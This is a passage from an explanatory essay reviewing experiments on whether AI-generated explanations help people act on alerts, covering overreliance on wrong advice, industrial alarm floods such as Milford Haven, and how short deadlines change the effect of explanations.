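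Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, which they had not planned in advance. People in every group followed right predictions more often, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been correct.

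The finding of unchanged accuracy is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people become 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by 2 points. A rise that small could easily go undetected in an experiment with 80 people per group.

People took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text. The recorded times leave out part of the delay an operator would face, because the clock started only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI with the two persuasive styles (23% and 24%) than with neutral explanations (31%) or none (30%), though these differences could be due to chance.

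Defenders of explained alerts have a fair objection that only slightly weakens the critics' main claim: no sensible plant would ask for an extremely persuasive alarm. This answers the evidence of slow responses, but the clearest rise in reliance came from the neutral text, which is the style a plant would choose. Lane and colleagues also did not ask GPT-4 to make its verdicts persuasive.

A better objection is that participants had no good way to test the explanations. Suppose they read that a student will pass because of a stable family and moderate study hours. They could confirm both facts in the table, but they couldn't tell from it whether those facts are enough for the student to pass.

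### Explanations that readers can test

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

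A second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, measured how often participants recovered from the AI's errors. Those who saw a written explanation recovered 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was right. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences in recovery across the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

By contrast, explanations improved scores on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. People who saw the explanation also recovered from the AI's errors more often than people who saw a probability (47.5% against 35.0%).

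The likely reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage, but to check a description of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which is about as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between experiments, so they cannot prove that ease of checking made the difference. In the first version of their paper they reported a "Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 they replaced it with the finding that no single kind of support works everywhere.

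The critics' case is therefore weakest where a written reason is easy to test, and a large gain on logic questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent reasons only persuade. But Cohen's participants mostly had scientific or technical backgrounds, earned money for correct answers, and did not have to run a plant while they reread the passage.

### 257 medical students

Khanna and colleagues tested explained and unexplained advice on 257 medical students in China, who were in their fourth to sixth years and had completed core hospital rotations. Each student worked through 15 cases, dividing 100 points among five possible diagnoses before seeing advice from GPT-4o and again afterwards. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw the clinical reasons for it. GPT-4o's advice was right 73.4% of the time. Students earned more for putting more points on the correct diagnosis, and "accuracy"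 here means the share of points they put there.

Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. The paper's abstract gives smaller effects, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Because the AI was right most of the time, the explanations improved decisions overall, by about 3 points, or about 2 using the abstract's figures.

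So this experiment supports the critics' claim about persuasion but contradicts their claim about decisions. With an AI this accurate, explanations would do net harm only if each point of accuracy lost when the AI's advice was wrong did roughly two and a half to three and a half times as much harm as a point lost when it was right. That could easily be true if the error meant missing a loss of cooling.

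The averages also hide who gains and who loses:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who started with the wrong diagnosis gained 13.8 points when the AI was right, while those who started with the right one lost 14.4 points when the AI was wrong. The second group matters most for safety because these students were in a position to catch the error. After wrong advice, they moved most of their points away from the correct diagnosis even without an explanation, and they moved more when the advice came with one.

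To measure how far students overrated the AI, Khanna and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If a student gives probability *p* to the diagnosis that the AI recommends, and the AI is right with probability *m*, the student's new probability should be

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/4)

The formula has a 4 because the AI's errors could fall on any of the other four diagnoses. A student with no idea starts at 20% for each diagnosis, so the formula gives exactly *m*, and the student should end up 73% sure of the AI's choice. A student who starts there and ends up 88% sure is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

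Working backwards like this, the researchers found that students with explanations treated right advice as though it came from an AI with 88.2% accuracy. That is 15.2 points too high, a gap the abstract emphasizes. But the figure was already 83.9% for students without explanations, so explanations account for only about 4 of those points, and most of the excess trust in right advice existed without them. For wrong advice, the figure was 75.8% without explanations and 79.2% with them.

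Explanations removed most of the benefit of showing probabilities. Some students saw the AI's advice as percentages for several diagnoses instead of a single answer. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, these students were 18.2% accurate, against 10.4% for students shown a single answer. With an explanation, their accuracy fell to 11.6%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation turned an uncertain forecast into a convincing story. If so, a confidence figure may not keep people cautious when an alert puts a paragraph of explanation beside it.

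Medical students are not experienced staff, but *Fool Me Once?* (2024) also tested doctors. Its 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, and explanations with correct content misled them into agreeing with the AI when its prediction was wrong. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the prediction, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning. Training evidently does not make people immune to a good explanation of a wrong answer, but how much it protects them is still unclear. The objection that most participants were not trained operators therefore casts more doubt on the size of the harm than on its existence.

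### What the operator knows and the system does not

Operators often know things that no sensor records, such as which valve a maintenance crew has just closed by hand. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

Researchers asked 752 online participants to predict hiring decisions from candidates' ratings. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI had the same ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, and decided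 again.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied on the AI less when they had an extra rating that it lacked, but people who saw its reasoning cut back less, and the rating improved their accuracy less. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, which suggests that shortening explanations will not remove the problem.

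Unused knowledge can explain only part of the smaller gain in accuracy among people who saw the AI's reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the person and was the better judge. People who saw reasoning therefore started from a higher score and had less to gain. The agreement figures are more direct evidence. In the second half, the informed person should have been a better judge than the AI, but people who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about 4 points more often.

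The effect is small, and "crowds out" is a strong phrase for it, since participants in every group made good use of what they knew. They were also lay people doing an artificial task without a tight deadline. Chen and colleagues think experts might be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning in their field's jargon.

Suppose the suction gauge on P-101 is under repair and reading low, and only the operator knows. The instruction "Start standby pump P-102 and stop P-101" doesn't show that the advice depends on that gauge. Adding "Suction pressure has fallen" makes this clear and may remind the operator to discount the reading. Chen and colleagues could not have found this benefit of explanations, because their AI lacked a fact but never relied on a false one.

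The example of a valve that a crew has closed by hand is closer to their experiment. An explanation blaming the strainer would not mention the valve, though every reading it cited could be correct. Participants in the experiment gave the missing fact too little weight even with it on the screen, and the operator would have to remember that the valve was closed.

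## The case for saying less: what alarm floods show

The experiments so far gave people one piece of advice at a time. A radiologist worked on one case, a screener at MIT Solve had one proposal open, and neither had to attend to anything else before deciding. In a plant, one fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, and each could come with its own paragraph of explanation. People who want less text in an emergency argue that an operator would not have time to read them all, even if every explanation were correct and nobody trusted any of them too much.

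### How one fault becomes a flood

Suppose the strainer at the inlet of cooling water pump P-101 blocks and nobody responds. The low-flow alarm comes first, then alarms for low suction pressure and low motor current. With less cooling water, the reactor warms up until its temperature crosses a "high" limit, then a "high-high" limit a few degrees above it. The reactor's pressure also crosses its high and high-high limits. A protection system then cuts off the feed, which adds alarms for low feed flow, a stopped feed pump and a closed valve, and the feed tank begins to overfill. All these alarms are true, but the blocked strainer caused every one.

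Many of the alarms in a flood also add little. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sort these alarms into types. Nuisance alarms have no operational importance, such as a low-pressure alarm during start-up, when the pressure is supposed to be low. Redundant alarms repeat what another alarm has already shown. For example, a "high" alarm adds nothing once the "high-high" alarm has sounded, and a low-flow alarm is expected once a pump has stopped. Other alarms are accurate and not redundant, but are minor compared with whatever else is happening.

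The same study describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes. The operators struggled to pick out the important ones, some of which were outside their direct view. The single button that silenced the noise also stopped all the lights flashing.

Two documents give widely used limits on alarm rates. The American one is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), a standard better known as ISA-18.2. Engineers usually cite it for three figures: about one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable, about two is the most an operator can manage for long, and more than ten is an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them.

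The British one, EEMUA 191, comes from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Its earlier editions described a steady rate of ten alarms in ten minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable". Under their looser limits for the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable and more than 100 is definitely excessive. The association published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024, and ISA has begun another revision of its standard, so the exact figures depend on the edition.

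The limits may be cautious. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment where students performed almost identically at every rate from one to ten alarms per ten minutes. They did significantly worse at 20, but grouping the alarms by priority on the display improved their performance at that rate by about 40%. Students are not operators, but the result suggests that people can handle a rising alarm rate up to a point, beyond which screen layout matters.

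### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. Staff shut most of them down but tried to keep running the one that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. According to a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut although the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed until it filled the vessel and escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there gave way, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

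In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes because it made the operators' response less effective. It also lists control-room graphics that gave no proper overview of the process, attempts to keep the unit running, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

The alarm flood was one of several causes, and it came late. By the last 11 minutes, the trouble had been building for hours. The most useful message would have been a single sentence, much earlier, saying that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. A program that compared the flow in with the flow out could have produced it. But a language model that took the valve's reported position as fact would have ruled out the real cause.

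### Ten seconds of reading per alarm

The Milford Haven count was 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. If each had come with a 40-word explanation, slightly shorter than the one for P-101, each explanation would have taken 10 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Reading all 275 would have taken 46 minutes, or 23 minutes each for two operators who divided them evenly.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Time to read 40 words for each | Share of one operator's time |
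|---|---|---|
| 1 (acceptable) | 10 seconds | 2% |
| 10 (threshold for a flood) | 100 seconds | 17% |
| 20 (students did worse) | 200 seconds | 33% |
| 60 | 600 seconds | 100% |
| 250 (Milford Haven at the end) | 2,500 seconds | 417% |

Even alarms without explanations are a burden at that rate. A line like "P-101 flow low, 62 m³/h" takes a little over a second to read, so reading 25 of them takes about half a minute, not counting the time to think about them or operate a control.

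One 40-word explanation for the whole group would take 10 seconds to read. A shorter one, such as "P-101 inlet probably blocked. The other 24 alarms follow from the loss of cooling water", would take about four. Either would also save the half minute it takes to read the 25 separate lines. In a severe flood, these reading times favour replacing a group of alarms with one explanation and rule out adding text to every alarm. A vendor could sell either as "AI-explained alarms".

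A plant could also explain only its most important alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that EEMUA and ISA both suggest a mix of 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. At 25 alarms a minute, that would mean a high-priority alarm every 48 seconds and 12.5 seconds of reading per minute. An operator would probably have time for this, but only if the priorities were right, and the investigation at Milford Haven found that the priorities there were poor.

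Replacing alarms also has drawbacks, including delay. The largest model in Klymenko's tests took 15 seconds to write its text. At Milford Haven's alarm rate, six more alarms would have arrived in that time, and any of them might have changed the diagnosis.

A wrong explanation also does more damage if it replaces alarms than if it appears alongside them. Suppose the real problem is a runaway reaction, but the system groups the reactor's temperature alarm with the pump's alarms. The operator reads that the pump caused the temperature alarm and no longer sees the separate alarm that might have raised doubt. Klymenko's detectors named the wrong cause in 10% of simulated incidents. That error rate may be tolerable if operators can check the explanation against the alarm list, but not if the explanation has replaced the list.

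### What happened when crews saw fewer alarms

Engineers can reduce alarm floods without a language model. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) reports that one refinery made its reduction with a vendor's software. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites an analysis in which two main alarms would have been enough to cover a three-day flood. Even a reduction this large does not necessarily improve operators' decisions.

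O'Hara and colleagues tested whether showing fewer alarms helps operators. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear power plant worked on a full simulator at Halden, in Norway. One set of rules removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about half. Another also removed redundant alarms, which cut the total by about three quarters. Each crew dealt with 16 disturbances, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers stopped the simulator three times during each disturbance, blanked the displays and asked the operators about the plant's recent, present and future state. This measures situation awareness better than asking people to rate their own.

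Reducing the number of alarms made little difference. The crews detected every disturbance and handled it effectively under all the alarm designs, and no design measurably changed plant performance. The designs had some effects on operators' task performance, workload and situation awareness, but these mostly depended on the scenario's complexity or when the researchers took the measurement. The researchers also ran so many statistical tests that chance alone would have produced a few such effects.

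The researchers counted a result as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%, which makes the shortage of effects more striking. But with only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The operators, however, preferred fewer alarms. All 12 ranked the unreduced set last, and ten ranked the largest reduction first. O'Hara and colleagues think performance hardly changed because the alarm systems were all well designed, the control room provided plenty of other information, and skilled operators changed their strategy when there were many alarms. One operator said that after recognising a disturbance he stopped using the alarm system and watched the process displays.

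If that explanation is right, it also applies to generated text. Crews who can work around the full set of alarms may gain little from a paragraph summarising them, at least in a modern control room. The gain could be larger in an older control room, where alarms are a main source of information about the plant. It should also be larger before operators have worked out what is wrong, because afterwards the explanation repeats what they already know.

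### Tiles, lists and paragraphs

The Loviisa operators' comments on the displays give less support to adding prose. Some alarms appeared on tiles, small panels in fixed positions that light up when an alarm is active. Others appeared as lines in a message list. The operators could recognise a tile by its position, often without reading it. Although each line in the lists was much shorter than a generated explanation, the lists took too long to read when there were many alarms, and operators abandoned them for the tiles or the process displays. They were also reluctant to scroll to alarms that had run off the page, and most stopped scrolling when they were busy.

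The operators did want the lists at other times. Tiles did not show when an alarm had started, what its limit was or which alarm had come first, and operators needed the sequence to work out what had set off a disturbance and how it had developed. They first wanted to see which alarms were active and where in the plant they were, and wanted detail later. This suggests that a written explanation might be more welcome ten minutes into a disturbance than in its first minute.

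The shortest text isn't always the best either. O'Hara and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 12 fighter pilots handled malfunctions during simulated missions better with complete warning messages than with abbreviated ones. Adding a picture of which switch to press to the complete messages didn't improve performance further. Operators may lose more time decoding an abbreviation than they save by reading fewer letters.

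### The second fault

Showing operators fewer alarms seems most likely to help when a second fault occurs during the alarm flood caused by the first. The earlier trials that O'Hara and colleagues review had conflicting results on whether it helps in that situation.

In one trial, seven two-person crews used an alarm system that removed either about half the alarms or none. They detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and filtering had little effect on this. In another trial, in Japan, nine three-person crews used a system that marked fewer alarms as urgent and coloured the rest by importance. The crews were no quicker to identify the first fault, but they found the second one sooner in three of four scenarios. They also acted sooner in two of the four. The researchers concluded that the system kept crews from fixating on the first fault.

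In an American trial with 15 licensed operators, researchers suppressed the alarms that normally accompany a reactor or turbine trip (an automatic shutdown). Operators then missed half as many unusual alarms as with a typical tile display. One operator still objected, because the timing of the normal alarms had helped the crew understand what was happening.

These results suggest that a short generated text could help by pointing out alarms that do not fit the main fault. "All alarms so far are normal for a loss of P-101, except high level in tank T-4" would take about four seconds to read and would direct the operator to a possible second fault. A text that explained only the main fault could strengthen the operator's fixation on it. None of these trials tested generated text, so this is an inference from what happened when simple rules sorted the alarms.

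The Loviisa operators set conditions for hiding alarms that would also apply to AI-written explanations. Ten of the 12 preferred to keep the less important alarms off the screen but available on request, and they did not want any alarm removed entirely. They used expected alarms to confirm that a shutdown was going as it should. Several worried that the stronger rules might remove something important, and one said he preferred the maximum reduction only assuming its logic was 100% correct, which nobody can assume of a language model.

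### Five alarms instead of 250

A more recent experiment cut the alarms much further. The people who ran it describe it in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021). Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with about seven years' experience on average, used a detailed simulator of their own process. In the scenario, a refrigeration compressor had tripped, and they had to isolate the plant while it burned off excess gas through the flare. They also had to find a valve that had stayed open when they tried to close it, although the display showed it as closed, much like the misleading valve at Milford Haven.

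The operators saw about 250 alarms in some scenarios and about five in others, where a "smart" alarm system took the state of the plant into account. In half the scenarios they had an automatic shutdown program called safe park, which reduced the number of control actions they had to take from about 120 to eight.

Operators rated their workload substantially lower on the NASA-TLX questionnaire with five alarms than with 250, but the plant flared about the same amount of material. Safe park reduced both workload and flaring. The account ends with the claim that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35–70%, but this range covers alarm design and automation together, and the improvement in flaring came from the automation.

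The null result is more informative because of how the researchers measured flaring. They added up the gas released between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve, so finding the valve sooner would usually mean a lower total. Removing 245 alarms apparently did not help operators find it much sooner. The display still showed the valve as closed, and to find it, an operator had to notice that the rest of the plant was behaving as if it were open. An explanation might have helped operators make that connection, but this experiment did not include one.

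The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), gives a more favourable result. It reports three levels of alarm management instead of two and six scenarios instead of four, and concludes that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance. But its statistical test combines workload and flaring, so a large drop in workload could produce a significant result even if flaring hardly changed. The drop in workload is the safer finding, and it is useful because an operator with spare attention is better able to handle whatever happens next. Still, in a simulator trial, showing trained operators far fewer alarms during a live emergency did not by itself reduce the damage.

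Operators may also need to learn how to use a new display. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial in which some strategies for responding to alarms worked well and others did not, so a display's effectiveness could depend on which strategy the operator used.

### An assistant that leaves things out

An assistant can also save time by shortening its messages to people who already know part of what they need. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this with 114 online participants. Each watched 24 constantly changing numbers, six for each of four drones, and had to click on any number that reached a critical value. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so participants had to spot the number themselves or understand a spoken alert. A scene lasted about 17 seconds and usually contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either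 75% or 30% of the coming problems.

One group's assistant named every problem in full, in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out. A typical message was "drone 3, battery low". The other group's assistant took account of the briefing. If participants had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, it said only "battery low" and used the time saved for problems they did not expect.

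| | Every problem in full | Tailored to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Detected after a briefing on few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Detected after a briefing on most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Late problems announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems detected | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Scenes in which participants found the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The difference after a thorough briefing could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. Participants with the tailored assistant were better at telling real problems from false ones, and did not simply click more often.

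Within the tailored group, the shortened messages averaged 1.7 seconds and the full ones 2.8 seconds. Participants found a correct number after 95.3% of the shortened messages and 97.9% of the full ones. Measured from the end of the message, they took 0.6 seconds longer to respond to the shortened ones, presumably because they had to work out which drone the message referred to. But because the shortened messages took 1.1 seconds less to play, participants still responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start.

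Despite this extra work, the two groups rated mental demand and frustration similarly, though they gave these ratings only once, at the end of a session of about 40 minutes.

After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had become critical. Overall, the group with the tailored assistant was about as accurate as the other group. One participant wrote that each alert "was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues cannot tell whether participants never formed a full picture of the scene or formed one and lost it. When a drone is about to crash, the operator's click matters more than what they remember afterwards, but an operator who has to brief the next shift also needs to remember what happened.

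The tailored assistant talked slightly more than the other assistant, so the result is weaker support for saying less than it appears. Across the 20 scenes, it delivered 49 messages, compared with 40, and used about 5% more speaking time. It said less about each problem but covered more of the problems that people did not know about, announcing 94.1% of those missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3% for the other assistant.

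That choice of problems may account for most of the benefit. The other assistant worked through problems in order of arrival and did not get to the late ones, so it was easy to outperform. An assistant that spoke in full sentences but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have done nearly as well. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant differed in what it announced, when it spoke and how much detail it gave, so they cannot attribute the benefit to the shorter wording.

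Participants in the experiment faced a severe deadline, but they were not trained operators, and the messages did not come from a language model. The messages named problems without giving reasons, so the experiment is evidence about how to word an alert, not about whether to explain one. Both assistants were also always right, so participants lost nothing by acting on only part of a message.

When participants acted correctly on an alert, they clicked before it had finished playing about three times in ten. That habit would be risky with an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

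The experimenters had written the briefings, so the assistant also had an accurate record of what each participant had been shown, which no plant system has. Two operators who get the same P-101 alarm may need different messages. One who ordered a strainer cleaning that morning needs only "P-101 suction low", while one who has just come on shift may need the whole explanation. To choose the right message, the system would have to estimate what each operator knows, and in a flood that changes with every gauge they look at. A message that is too short for its reader could refer to several faults. When a shortened alert could refer to two critical numbers, participants caught both only 70% of the time.

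## Does the benefit survive a short deadline?

The explanation of the P-101 alarm is 51 words long and takes about 13 seconds to read. An operator with 25 seconds to act would have 12 left to check the suction gauge and start the other pump, while an operator with only 12 seconds to act could not finish reading.

Advocates and critics of explained alerts might agree on whether explanations help an operator who has ten minutes, but disagree when the operator has 12 seconds. An explanation could help equally at any deadline, help less as the deadline gets shorter, or do harm when the deadline is below some limit. These invented figures show the accuracy each possibility would produce.

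| | Accuracy with 25 seconds | Accuracy with 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 80% | 72% |
| With explanation, if it helps equally | 86% | 78% |
| With explanation, if it helps less | 86% | 74% |
| With explanation, if it does harm | 86% | 68% |

An experiment has to vary both the deadline and the reasons to tell these patterns apart. It also has to measure more than accuracy. People who think fluent reasons are persuasive would expect a hurried operator to check less, and more errors could then get through without accuracy falling, as with the hundred alerts.

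### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft varied an automated aid's transparency and the time limit in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting the aid's advice.

In a later version of the task, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, the better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and each mission weights these differently. Conditions along the route, such as rain, change the vehicles' scores. When the aid is wrong, it has left out one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect. The more transparent display adds bar charts showing which conditions the aid counted and how much it added or subtracted for each, so a careful participant can see the mistake.

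Under the shorter deadline of 12 seconds, Tatasciore and Loft's participants used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. Greater transparency made them more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

So transparency still helped, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In the "helps equally" row of the table, people with an explanation beat people without one by 6 points at 12 seconds, but both groups lose 8 points when the deadline shortens. If explanations reduced the harm, people who had one would lose less, for example falling only from 86% to 84%.

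The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Tatasciore and colleagues put the effect of transparency on accuracy in the laboratory's earlier experiments at *d* = 0.43, meaning the average improvement was 0.43 times the spread of improvements from person to person. If those improvements follow a bell curve, about two people in three do better with the more transparent display. In their own two experiments, however, greater transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate. The accuracy gain they report comes from pooling the laboratory's work.

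Most of the gain also comes from accepting correct advice more often. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which used a similar task, participants accepted 94% of correct advice with the more transparent display and 88% with the less transparent one, but the more transparent display did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes Tatasciore and Loft's result similarly, and adds that transparency made their participants more inclined to agree with the aid.

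Their experiment is evidence against explanations helping more under a short deadline. They also report no reversal at 12 seconds, which is evidence against harm. The experiment does not settle whether the benefit stayed the same or shrank. The explanations it tested were charts, which people can scan for the one bar that matters. A paragraph that takes 13 seconds to read could easily not help at a deadline where a chart still helps.

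### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules. It gave the best answer about 60% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A passable answer earned half a mark, so the AI alone would have scored 70%.

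In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. One group saw the advice and reason immediately, a second had to answer first and could then revise, and a third got a random mix of immediate advice, later advice and no advice. About half the participants also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that gave them 60 seconds per puzzle. The first figure in each pair in the table is without timers, and the second is with them.

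| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Imperfect advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice and reason immediately | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice and reason after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice immediately were the fastest of the three groups with AI and about as accurate as the others. But they followed the AI's wrong or second-best answers 59% of the time, compared with 41% without timers. This fits the prediction that hurried people accept more AI errors while their accuracy barely changes.

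The advantage over having no AI appears to grow under pressure, from 11 points to 23. Tatasciore and Loft did not find such an effect, and the evidence for it here is weak. The groups without AI were small, and in an earlier experiment with 159 people, where the timers came and went every five minutes, unaided scores did not fall under pressure. That comparison was less clear, though, because people who had worked against the timers kept up their speed after the timers disappeared. More importantly, everyone who got advice also got a reason for it, so the experiment can show the combined effect of advice and reasons under pressure, but not what the reasons add.

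Participants could also answer after the 60 seconds ran out, though the display turned red and started counting into negative numbers.

Swaroop and colleagues then divided participants into two equal groups by how often they followed imperfect advice. With or without timers, those who followed it less often outscored both the AI and people without AI. With timers, the other half, the overreliers, outscored people without AI but not the AI. Part of this difference arises because people who copy an AI's mistakes will struggle to beat it. But when the researchers grouped people by how they behaved in the first ten minutes, much the same difference appeared in the next ten, so overreliance seems to be a fairly stable habit. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely.

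On hard puzzles with timers, overreliers scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to give their own answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate advice. A plant might be able to identify its overreliers in simulator training, where instructors can deliberately give wrong advice, but it would be hard to justify slowing those operators down during a real emergency.

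### Thirty seconds to earn a bonus

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 online participants the task that Schemmer and colleagues had used, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw influential words highlighted, and a third saw the verdict with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Everyone answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer.

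Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure:

- Ordinary: a bonus of $0.50 for every correct answer.
- Financial: the same bonus, and a loss of $0.80 for every wrong answer.
- Time: the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

Under ordinary conditions, ChatGPT's explanations improved both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, as people switched to right advice more often and resisted wrong advice more often. Either kind of pressure cancelled this improvement. Under time pressure, both ratios and accuracy fell for people with either kind of explanation, although those with ChatGPT's explanations remained slightly more accurate than the others.

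This looks like the second pattern, in which explanations help less as time shrinks, but the evidence is weak. Each participant received wrong advice in only four of the eight timed reviews. In the statistical analysis, neither the kind of pressure nor the kind of explanation reliably predicted switching to right advice. The highlighting also reduced such switching under ordinary conditions, whereas Schemmer and colleagues found an increase with the same task and almost the same screen, so the results appear to depend heavily on who takes part.

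Haduong and Smith think that rushed participants relied on the AI, and one wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". That would explain why they resisted wrong advice less often, but not why they also switched to right advice less often, since relying on the AI would have made them switch more.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may explain the rest. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two earlier experiments on AI advice and time. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first, and those with more time were more willing to adopt the AI's recommendation. In both, people short of time tended to stay with whichever answer came first. Haduong and Smith's participants had already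 given their own answer, so some may have stuck to it while others gave in to the AI. At the pump, operators would see the AI's answer first, so those short of time might stay with it.

Participants spent about 20 seconds on each timed review, compared with 30 on untimed ones, so they hurried more than the limit required. A visible countdown may therefore reduce accuracy even when there is time to read. When participants stood to lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but did no better.

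### Whether anyone reads the reasons

If operators don't read an explanation, it takes little of their time but also gives them little help. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) measured both the effect of an explanation and the time people spent on it. Each of the 126 online participants steered a ship among six others. One of the six was secretly hunting or shadowing the participant's ship, and the participant had to work out which one it was and what it was doing. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect in yellow. Half the participants also saw a line of text explaining why, for example that the suspect "has been shadowing your ship for 13 out of the last 15 moves".

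The aid was right 87% of the time, and people using it were right 75% of the time, well above their unaided scores. Adding a written reason made no measurable difference to accuracy (*d* = 0.13) or to the number of moves people took before deciding, but it raised trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 68% of the time without the reason and 74% of the time with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

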